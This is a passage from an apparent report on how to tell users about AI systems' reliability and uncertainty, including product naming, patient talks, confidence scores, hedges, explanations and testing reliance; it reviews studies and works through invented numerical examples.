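If a system fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses and someone uses it 200 times a year, the chance that they see no failure in the first year is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. If the system failed only once in 100,000 uses, the chance would be 99.8%. Most users of either system would therefore see no failure in the first year, although one system is a hundred times as dangerous as the other. By the rule of three, a user of the worse system would need about 3,000 uses, or 15 years, to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

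People who are too pessimistic about a system that rarely fails will probably change their minds as they see it succeed, but those who are too optimistic will see the same successes and have no reason to change theirs. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the stated figure kept its influence when the model's observed score was perfect and lost most of it when the score was poor. If that pattern also holds for rare failures, which neither paper tested, the first description will keep its influence longest for the systems whose users are least able to check it.

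Developers, hospitals and carmakers therefore can't count on users to discover a system's limits. Evidence about rare failures has to come from the people who ran the tests, because they have seen thousands of cases.

### Product names

A product's name is often the first thing people learn about its reliability, and it may be the only thing they remember. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American non-profit, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone about five systems that steer and control speed but need constant supervision by a driver (*What's in a name?*, 2020). Interviewers gave each driver the names of two of the systems, but not their manufacturers, and asked what would be safe to do while each system was running.

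According to InsideEVs' *IIHS*, a news story about the survey, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Tesla's "Autopilot". The figure was 33% for Nissan's "ProPilot Assist" and 27% for Cadillac's "Super Cruise". About 6% thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

The answers had little to do with what the systems could do. Digital Trends pointed out that Autopilot and Super Cruise performed essentially the same functions, and that Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions. Tesla's manual told drivers to keep their hands on. Yet of all the systems, drivers were most likely to think hands-free driving was safe with Autopilot. David Harkey, the institute's president, said of the manual's instruction that the "message clearly hasn't reached everybody", as Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

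Tesla replied that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot. That is a fair objection, since owners know more about the system than its name. But their experience is mostly of uneventful journeys, which would not correct the belief that it is safe to let go of the wheel. Many of the drivers surveyed had also probably heard of Autopilot from the news or Tesla's publicity, so the survey can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of what people already associated with it. An experiment could separate the two by giving an unknown system different names.

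Customers who feel misled by such messages may find it hard to get redress as a group. In October 2026 a US appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California pursue class actions over the company's claims about self-driving, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the judges did so because nobody had proved that all the customers saw the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware. The court did not rule on whether the statement was true.

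By the same reasoning, product names deserve as much care as written claims. Customers may not visit a particular web page, but nearly all of them know the product's name. A company could test a name as the institute did, by asking people who know nothing else about the product what they could safely do while using it. If many of them give a dangerous answer, correcting it in the manual won't help customers who never open it.

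### Talking to patients before surgery

A conversation has an advantage over a name or a manual because the listener can ask questions. *Patient-Centred Communication About AI-Related Information in Perioperative Care* (Gökmen and Demir Gökmen, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such conversations with 120 adults awaiting surgery at a hospital in Ağrı, Türkiye. A nurse spoke with half of them for five to seven minutes and invited questions. The nurse explained that AI may support health professionals but does not replace them, that the care team remains responsible for decisions, that information from AI may be general or uncertain, and that professionals have to interpret it for each patient. The other half had a talk of similar length about routine preparation for surgery that did not mention AI. The trial did not involve using AI in any patient's care.

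| Outcome | Scale | Talk about AI | Routine talk | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about AI | 4 to 20 | 7.33 | 11.70 | −2.51 |
| Clarity of information | 4 to 20 | 17.20 | 12.80 | 2.30 |
| Trust in the clinical team | 4 to 20 | 16.20 | 12.43 | 1.95 |
| Anxiety before surgery | 4 to 20 | 9.28 | 12.48 | −1.15 |

These effects are unusually large for a six-minute conversation. The effect size *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −2.51 means that the average patient who had the AI talk felt less uncertain than about 99% of those who had the routine talk.

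The questions explain much of the result. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen wrote the items on uncertainty, clarity and trust for this trial, and the items closely matched what the nurses said. Patients in the comparison group had heard nothing on the subject. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen call these three effects largely a consequence of the design.

The result for anxiety is more persuasive because it comes from an established questionnaire that does not mention AI. After adjustment for initial anxiety, the groups differed by 2.56 points, more than the 2 points the researchers had set in advance as meaningful to patients. Anxiety fell by at least 2 points in 48 of the 60 patients who had the AI talk and in only one of the others. But patients and nurses knew which talk each patient had received, and patients answered shortly afterwards in the same building and may have wanted to please. In the AI group,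 anxiety had already begun to rise again by the second measurement, before the operation. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen think the AI talk probably did reduce anxiety, but probably by less than the study measured.

Even if every number were exact, the greater trust would not show that patients' trust was better calibrated. The researchers assigned patients at random, and the same six nurses gave both kinds of talk, so the clinical team was equally trustworthy for both groups. Since one group trusted the team much more, the two groups can't both have been perfectly calibrated, and the trial had no measure of the team's performance that could show which group's trust was closer to what the team deserved. The questions were also about trust in the team, not in AI.

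The fall in uncertainty is just as ambiguous. The questions measured how uncertain patients felt, without testing whether what they believed was true. Patients may have understood the limits of AI better, or they may have concluded that someone at the hospital had checked the AI thoroughly, a possibility that Gökmen and Demir Gökmen raise themselves. A few factual questions, such as "Can the AI be wrong about you even if it is usually right?", would help distinguish these explanations.

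A hospital could reasonably use such a talk just to relieve anxiety before an operation, which is worthwhile in itself. Other hospitals could also copy the nurses' list of things they must not say, such as that AI is always accurate or that it decides a patient's care. A hospital that does use AI would need to tell patients more, because "the care team remains responsible" leaves out how often the software is wrong and whether anyone has time to check it.

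### Written limits, worked failures and practice

People can learn a system's limits in three main ways before they use it. They can read about them, for example in a model card. They can study an example of a failure that shows what the system got wrong and what the right answer was. Or they can practise on cases with known answers and get feedback.

| Method | What people can learn | Evidence so far | Main danger |
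|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits | How often the system fails, and in which conditions | Stated accuracy affects how often people follow a model, but less so once they have seen it perform (Yin and colleagues) | People forget the text or never read it |
| Worked failures | What a failure looks like | Demonstrating a weakness had no detectable effect beyond that of ordinary examples (Ventura and colleagues) | People watch for that failure and miss others |
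| Practice with feedback | When their own judgement is better than the system's | Scores after 20 cases strongly affected how often people followed a model (Rechkemmer and Yin) | The practice cases give a false idea of how often the system fails |

The evidence that practice helps is indirect. Halfway through the speed-dating experiments, people received two overall scores rather than the answer for each case, so they could learn how good the model was but not where it went wrong. Feedback on each case doesn't guarantee success either. The people who judged robot specifications for Siu and colleagues got feedback on practice questions and still answered fewer than half of the real questions correctly.

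There is still a good argument for practice where failures are rare, because a trainer can show people in an hour failures they might not meet in years of work. This works only if the trainer chooses the cases deliberately. The made-up lung software, for example, missed 12 of 200 nodules on newer scanners. If each radiologist practised on ten of those nodules drawn at random, more than half of the radiologists would see no misses and might leave trusting the software more than when they arrived.

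A better session might use 12 scans from both kinds of scanner. Four would show a nodule that the software missed. Another four would show a nodule that the software marked but radiologists often overlook, so that radiologists also learn when to rely on it. The remaining four would be ordinary scans, including some of healthy lungs. For each scan, the radiologist would write down their own reading, then look at the software's marks, and then see the right answer. Yin and colleagues recommend having people try the task themselves first, because they can then judge how much help they need.

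Practice cases help people recognise failures, but they can also make failures seem more common than they are. Someone who has just watched the software miss four nodules may expect it to miss a third of them in routine use. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants lowered their estimates of a system's accuracy after seeing a series of obvious errors, even though its accuracy was constant. The trainer should therefore say that the hospital picked the scans to show how the software fails, and give the real miss rates for both kinds of scanner straight afterwards, so that people rely on the written limits to judge how often to expect a failure.

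Practice sessions suit radiologists, who will use the software thousands of times, better than patients, who will encounter it once or twice and don't read scans. A hospital would also have to repeat the session after a major update, using cases from tests of the new version, because radiologists who have learned to watch for one kind of miss may overlook another.

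## Showing uncertainty for each output during use

Practice cases can teach radiologists how often the lung software misses nodules on older scanners, but not whether it has missed one on the scan in front of them. To help users judge individual outputs, many products attach a signal to each one, such as a percentage, a phrase like "I'm not sure", or a highlight on a doubtful sentence. A prediction set also does this, since a longer list of diagnoses shows more doubt. The signal helps only if wrong outputs look more doubtful than right ones and the person who sees a doubtful output can do something better than accept it.

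### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that 80% of the answers marked "80%" are right. It discriminates if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, and a score can have either property without the other.

Suppose a program diagnoses ten patients and gets eight right. Two made-up confidence scores rate its diagnoses as follows.

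| | Eight right diagnoses | Two wrong diagnoses | Calibrated | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 80% each | 80% each | Yes | No |
| Score B | 99% each | 95% each | No | Yes |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor choose which patients to recheck. A doctor with time to recheck two of the ten would have to pick them at random, with a 62% chance of missing both errors. Score B is too high, and a doctor who took "95%" literally would see little reason to worry. But a doctor who had learned to recheck anything below 99% would catch both errors.

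Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUC, here by comparing the scores of right answers with those of wrong ones. Score A has an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing, and Score B has a perfect AUC of 1.

Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. The developer can relabel Score B's two values with the success rates seen in tests, but relabelling can't separate ten identical scores. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), the AI model GPT-4.1 had to pick puzzle pieces from a person's description. Its internal probabilities averaged 97%, but it picked the right piece only 53% of the time. Rescaling the probabilities cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.44 to 0.16. The AUC was 0.64 before and 0.62 after, so the rescaled probabilities were no better at picking out errors.

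*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) proposes that vendors promise hospitals well-calibrated probabilities, and that hospitals investigate or suspend a system whose calibration gets materially worse. This is reasonable because clinicians will assume a stated probability is accurate. But Score A would meet this requirement, so a hospital should also ask how often the system was wrong at each level of confidence. It could print the answer beside the score: "In our tests, 4 in 100 high-confidence results were wrong, and 30 in 100 low-confidence results." If the two error rates were nearly equal, the score would not be worth showing.

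### Percentages beside each answer

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked people to predict whether someone had a high income, with help from a model. People followed the model more often when it showed high confidence, as they should. But their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the model. As in the calculation for the two hospitals, if the model and people on their own are both right in 60% of the model's low-confidence cases, people gain nothing by rejecting its advice.

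A low confidence score is most useful when it leads to another test or a colleague's opinion rather than a second guess. Displaying scores is less useful if the hospital doesn't say what to do about a low one.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared confidence scores alone with scores plus explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations but did not improve results compared with the scores alone.

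Later experiments have not been much more encouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 US graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw a bar showing how uncertain the model was about the whole answer. They were less confident in their final answers than people who saw no bar, but agreed with the model about as often. They got 62% of the questions right, compared with 66% for those without the bar, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

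The bar showed the number the model gave when asked how uncertain it was. Models tend to be overconfident in such answers, but Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept these numbers because real products would show them. The result is therefore good evidence of how people respond to the scores they are likely to see, but weak evidence of how they would respond to better ones.

### What "I'm not sure" is worth

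The wording of an answer can strongly affect whether people rely on it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Phrases with almost the same meaning could have different effects. People relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's".

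Language models seldom use this influence well. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Its percentages imply roughly these counts for 1,000 answers:

| | Hedged | Not hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 110 | 334 | 444 |
| Right | 62 | 494 | 556 |
| Total | 172 | 828 | 1,000 |

A user who checked only the hedged answers would find 110 errors and miss 334. The AUC was 0.56, only slightly better than guessing. The models were wrong unusually often because some questions left out information needed to answer them, such as which person or place was meant. The models attempted 471 answers to such questions, but they pointed out the missing information or said what they had assumed in only 27.

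A model's internal probabilities may indicate its errors better than its wording does. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, with the confidence of people who read its explanation. Their "calibration gap" is the difference in how closely the two match actual accuracy, and their "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones.

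In the first experiment, people who read the models' ordinary explanations of multiple-choice or trivia answers overestimated the chance that the answers were right. The second experiment varied the length of the explanation and whether it began by expressing low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

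The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers also chose questions to cover the whole range of confidence, so doubtful answers were more common than in ordinary use. Still, the finding suggests that developers could make hedges more informative by basing them on a measurement instead of leaving the wording to the model. Zhou and colleagues argue that the usual training makes this harder, because it rewards answers that people rate highly, and people mark down expressions of uncertainty.

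Hedges can improve decisions even when they appear on both right and wrong answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no questions. Most saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong, and could follow links or search the internet.

| | Agreed with the AI | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with some answers hedged "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
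| AI with some answers hedged "It's unclear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. People must have become better at choosing which answers to reject, because the AI was right exactly half the time and rejecting more answers indiscriminately would not have raised accuracy. Some participants said that the hedges prompted them to open the links or search for themselves.

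The last row shows that people without the AI did at least as well as those with the best version of it. They also took about half a minute less per question than people who had the AI without hedges. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people with access to it got 33% of the answers right, compared with 65% for people without it. Hedging reduced the harm from the AI's answers but did not eliminate it. A more accurate AI would have compared better with no AI, but hedges might then have led people to reject more good answers.

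### Putting the hedge in the right place

Poelitz and colleagues tested how much it matters where hedges are placed. Their 210 British participants read recorded conversations in which a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 chose one. Participants took the person's role and decided whether to accept the choice or do something else, such as undo it or ask for an explanation. Most could not see the piece. GPT-4.1 had chosen correctly only about 36% of the time.

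One group saw the AI's original messages, which often just repeated the person's vague description. Another saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely. Two more groups saw the precise descriptions with hedges added to some of them. In one of these groups, hedges appeared only on wrong choices, and on about half of those. In the other, they appeared where the AI's own stated beliefs were most uncertain. A final group saw the original messages and the puzzle board.

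The last column below uses the acceptance rates to calculate the number of good decisions for 100 choices, of which 36 are right. A good decision means accepting a right choice or not accepting a wrong one.

| What participants saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Good decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42 |
| Precise description | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| Description, hedges on errors | 74% | 36% | 67 |
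| Description, hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 68 |

When hedges marked the AI's actual errors, people did about as well as those who could see the board. No real product can place hedges this way, because a developer who knew which answers were wrong would correct them. When hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty, people accepted fewer choices of both kinds than with the description alone, and made no more good decisions. These last differences could be due to chance, but the results showed no sign of the benefit that came from marking actual errors.

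The AI's uncertainty was a very poor guide to its errors. The researchers hedged 42 of its choices based on that uncertainty, and 29 of them (69%) were wrong. Hedging choices at random would have given about 64%. People had no way of knowing this and took the hedges seriously. When a right choice was hedged, 49% of people accepted the choice, compared with 87% of those who saw the same choice without a hedge.

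Describing the piece precisely, the simplest change, raised the number of good decisions from 42 to 56 without any estimate of confidence. It let people compare the AI's choice with what they had asked for. But the system is usually wrong, so someone who rejected everything would make 64 good decisions. Even the best results are only slightly better than that, so a signal on each output can't make up for the system's errors.

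### Highlighting or hiding doubtful passages

A long answer can contain both true and false statements, so some designers mark the doubtful parts. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared marking doubtful parts with removing them. They showed 148 of their IBM colleagues AI-written biographies of little-known people, in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. Participants then judged whether a statement about each person was correct, and could check the person's Wikipedia page.

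| Version of the biography | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 78% |
| Doubtful parts removed and replaced by "[..]" | 86% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% |

People whose text had the doubtful parts removed or blurred did significantly better than people who saw them highlighted, and rated the AI as more trustworthy. Their higher trust was reasonable, since the biographies they read no longer contained false statements. People who saw the doubtful parts highlighted opened the Wikipedia page in 37% of cases, compared with 58% for people who read the unchanged text. This difference may be due to chance, but perhaps some people treated the highlights as a substitute for checking.

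Human reviewers had already checked every fact in this experiment, so the doubtful parts were exactly the false ones, but software would make mistakes. A typical biography had 34 facts, about 15 of them wrong. Suppose software flagged 12 of the 15 wrong facts and 4 of the 19 right ones. Removing everything it flagged would leave 18 facts, 3 of them wrong. The text would be much more accurate, but readers would lose four true facts and have no warning about the three remaining errors. With highlighting, they could still read all 34 facts.

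Removal therefore suits details the reader can do without, such as the year someone moved to Paris. It is riskier in medical advice, where removing a true but uncertain warning about mixing two drugs could do more harm than highlighting it.

### Finer detail and tools for checking

Villavicencio and colleagues also tested showing uncertainty at two finer levels. One group saw words shaded in red, with darker shades for higher model uncertainty. Another group saw a diagram that divided the answer into a claim and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own uncertainty.

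Shading the words made people agree with the model more often (73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no uncertainty). Agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the model was right or wrong. The shading showed how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely the statement was to be true. For example, a model may split its probability between "doctor" and "physician" even though the medical claim is the same with either word.

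The diagram did not change how often people agreed, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web less. One participant explained that the AI tool seemed to "summarize all key information". Neither of the finer displays made people more accurate. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers estimated uncertainty, so the level of detail alone may not have caused these effects.

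Another approach is to make checking quicker. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group saw the whole article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation by another AI.

| Help with checking | Time per answer | Accepted overall | Right overall | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
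|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a manager who looked only at accuracy and time would choose the AI explanation. But people who had the explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They scored well overall because most answers were correct and they accepted nearly all of the correct ones.

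The passages cut the time people took by over a quarter and did not lead them to accept more errors. They worked less well for answers that drew on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to an animal. For those, people did best with the full text.

Irons and colleagues told participants that the second AI would explain why it thought an answer was correct or not, but they had instructed it to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. An AI instructed to look for errors might have helped people find more of them. The result is still a reason for caution about products in which an AI explains its own answers, because those explanations usually argue for the answer too.

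Most chatbot users get little material to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots. Among chatbot answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation and received a reply from the user, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. The software that detected these appeals made mistakes, and the saved records may have lost some links, but the gap is too wide for detection errors alone to explain. Users were slightly more likely to ask for evidence when an answer expressed uncertainty. The records don't show whether the uncertainty caused this, or whether users who didn't ask had checked elsewhere.

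### Why explanations make wrong answers convincing

Explanations of single outputs often make people more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes this as a finding of earlier research, and the word shading and AI explanations above had much the same effect. This happens because people can use an explanation to spot errors only if wrong answers tend to have worse explanations, and a language model can usually write a fluent defence of a right or wrong answer.

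Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and its explanations convince the reader for 63 of the 70 right answers and 27 of the 30 wrong ones. Of the 90 answers with convincing explanations, 63 are right, which is still 70%. The reader is no better able to tell which answers are right, but probably feels more certain. Now suppose the reader sees a passage from the source instead, and it seems to support 63 of the right answers but only 6 of the wrong ones. Of those 69 answers, 63 are right, or 91%.

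Explanations also take effort to check. Checking an argument properly can take as long as answering the question, so a reader in a hurry may notice that there is an argument without checking it. This would also fit the finding that longer explanations made people more confident without being more accurate. An explanation is more likely to help if it points to something the reader can check faster than they could do the task, such as a spot on a scan or a sentence in a contract. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which sources helped people reject wrong answers, and other research in which questions that made people think about an answer helped them notice its flaws.

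### Clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians, who know far more about their subject than most participants in these experiments, can recognise a bad explanation. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others with predictions from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to overdiagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction.

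| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 2.9 points higher |
| Ordinary model with explanations | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with explanations | 9.1 points lower |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven percentage points, much more than the ordinary model raised it. Its explanations highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, which should have warned the clinicians, but showing them recovered only about two of the lost points, and even that could be due to chance. The clinicians were answering an online survey and could not examine a patient or order a test, so they may have relied on the AI more than they would on a ward. They also had more time and fewer interruptions than on most wards.

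Other clinical studies have had better results with explanations. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025. Of the 53 that included explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 found improvements in understanding or diagnostic accuracy, and 22 found that some formats added mental work or led to over-reliance. Since these counts total 60, at least seven studies found both.

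One study gave clinicians both right and wrong recommendations. Those who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Over-reliance was more likely when an explanation seemed very reassuring or when clinicians were short of time. Studies that trained clinicians to use the tools and understand explanations and uncertainty reported better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance, especially among beginners.

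The counts need cautious interpretation, because a study that reports a benefit may have measured something other than calibrated trust. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 asked clinicians about it, and only 6 compared clinicians' trust or reliance with whether the AI was right. Strong and colleagues recommend measuring stated trust, behaviour and calibration together. A hospital considering a confidence display could ask the vendor how often clinicians accepted the software's wrong outputs with and without the display.

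### Drivers

A driver in an automated car doesn't have time to read an explanation, but can look at the road and take the wheel. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator where the car drove itself through snow. Only one group saw a display that continuously showed how able the car was to keep driving. On average, these drivers took control faster when they needed to than those without the display, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

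In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, another simulator study from 2013, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed some drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision than drivers who did not see the symbol. They also understood better what the automation could get wrong, and they reported trusting it more, whereas Helldin's drivers reported trusting it less when they were shown its uncertainty. People drove more safely with the display in both experiments, so a trust questionnaire alone would have been a poor measure of whether the displays worked.

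*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) tested a display that combined a number with a stylised heartbeat that changed with the car's uncertainty. Drivers adjusted how much they watched the road and took over more safely, but the display added to their workload and made other tasks harder. Carmakers that advertise automated driving as a chance to answer emails would have to consider these drawbacks.

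These results are more encouraging than most of those with written answers, probably because the drivers could act on a warning. People who struggle with the same medical questions as an AI gain little from knowing that its answers are uncertain, whereas most drivers can steer through a stretch of road that the automation handles poorly. But researchers in a simulator control both the failures and the display, so they can make sure that a warning comes before the danger. A real car may mistake a lorry for the sky with high confidence, and so give no warning. Drivers who have learned to look up only when the display changes would then react more slowly than drivers who never had one.

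### Deciding before seeing the advice

All these displays try to improve how people judge advice they have already seen. Another remedy is to have people make their own decision first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, along with two other ways to make them think, delaying the advice and showing it only on request. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose designs by customer satisfaction would tend to drop the most effective ones.

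Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and this may be because people are reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it. Whether this helps depends again on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. Deciding first would protect the specialist who is right 97% of the time from weaker software, but it could deprive a novice of help.

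Asking users to decide before they see the AI's advice may also preserve doubts that the advice would remove. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer difficult questions. They declined far less often when they could consult an AI. This also happened in an experiment with 310 people where every AI answer was wrong. In another, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The advice still made them more confident, though by less than when no money was at stake. A form that asks radiologists for their own reading first should therefore offer "unsure" as an answer, so that a later change from "unsure" to "no nodule" is at least visible.

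The time it takes to decide before seeing a system's output depends on how people already work. The Thai radiologists who read each image before looking at the software's output would only have to record a conclusion they had already reached. For radiologists who look at the software's marks first, a separate reading might add 30 seconds per scan, or a little over eight hours per 1,000 scans. Most hospitals would think that worthwhile if it prevented five missed nodules, since each would take about an hour and 40 minutes of a radiologist's time, but the time would be wasted if it prevented none. These figures are invented, but a hospital could measure its own. A driver with two seconds to react has no time to decide first.

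A hospital could save time by requiring a first reading only for scans from Scanner 3, where tests have shown that the software misses more nodules, and for a random sample of the rest. This would be safer than requiring one only for scans on which the software reports low confidence, because that would miss the errors it makes with high reported confidence, which radiologists are most likely to accept.

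## Testing whether the message worked and revising it

A rule about Scanner 3 helps only if radiologists understand it and act on it. A hospital can check both by trying the message on a small group before sending it to everyone.

### A test before release

Suppose the hospital wants to replace a general warning about the lung software with a specific one about older scanners. Its test needs four parts.

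1. **A comprehension test.** Radiologists read the message, put it away and answer factual questions, such as "Of 200 nodules on older scanners, about how many does the software miss?" They also say what they would do if the software had not marked a spot that worried them on a Scanner 3 image. That answer matters more, because someone who forgets the number can still act correctly.
2. **A decision task that includes wrong outputs.** Radiologists read scans with known answers. For each scan they record their own answer, see the software's output and then give a final answer. As in a practice session, the hospital has to add errors deliberately.
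3. **A comparison group.** The hospital randomly assigns half of the radiologists to read the old warning and then gives both groups the same scans. Without this group, it couldn't tell the effect of the message from the effect of practice.
4. **Results split by expertise.** A message can help trainees and harm specialists, and the average would hide both effects.

The hospital should decide beforehand which result would make it reject the message. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in how often people accept wrong outputs, each group must judge about 100 wrong outputs. Ten radiologists could judge ten each, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so each group would need more than ten people. Small hospitals would have to run the test together.

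Researchers seldom test the people who will use a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used novices. Grouping results by people's self-rated skill may not be enough. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chatbot, and self-rated data literacy did not reliably predict which people did better with which tool. Participants' first answers in the decision task are a better guide to skill, because they show how accurate each person is without help.

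### Measures of reliance

The simplest measures come from the final answers:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs shown

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ right outputs shown

The hospital can also ask radiologists how often they think the software is right:

calibration gap = estimated accuracy − true accuracy

Someone who believes that 80%-accurate software is right 90% of the time has a gap of +10 points. The hospital should average the sizes of the gaps and ignore their signs, because otherwise one person's +20 and another's −20 would average to zero, as if both were right.

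The first two measures can't distinguish a person who followed the advice from one who had already reached the same answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore count only cases where the person's first answer and the advice differ, and one of them is right. Their measure has two parts:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

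relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

A perfect user would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues tested these measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake, with or without highlights on the words behind the AI's advice. Highlights raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 72% without highlights and 69% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

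The AI was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues picked the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, which gave them enough errors to study. Participants therefore had less reason to switch to the AI's answer than they would have had in ordinary use. A hospital that adds errors to its own test should expect staff to be somewhat more cautious in the test than on the wards. It should also weight the results by how often the software is really wrong before estimating the effect on patients.

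The two-part measure has other limits. A specialist who reads 97 of 100 scans correctly without the AI leaves at most three scans on which to measure relative AI reliance. Recording an answer first can also make people agree less with the AI, as it did with the veterinary radiologists. If staff will see the software's output immediately in practice, the hospital should run part of the test that way and use the simpler rates.

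### A hundred decisions

A message can reduce over-reliance and still make decisions worse. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 80 of 100 cases. With the old message, users accept 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The new message is "The system often makes mistakes. Check every result carefully." Users who read it accept 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. When they reject an answer, they give the opposite one. (The numbers are invented.)

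| | Final decision | Old message | New message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer accepted | Right | 72 | 56 |
| Right answer rejected | Wrong | 8 | 24 |
| Wrong answer accepted | Wrong | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong answer rejected | Right | 8 | 12 |
| **Correct final decisions** | | **80** | **68** |

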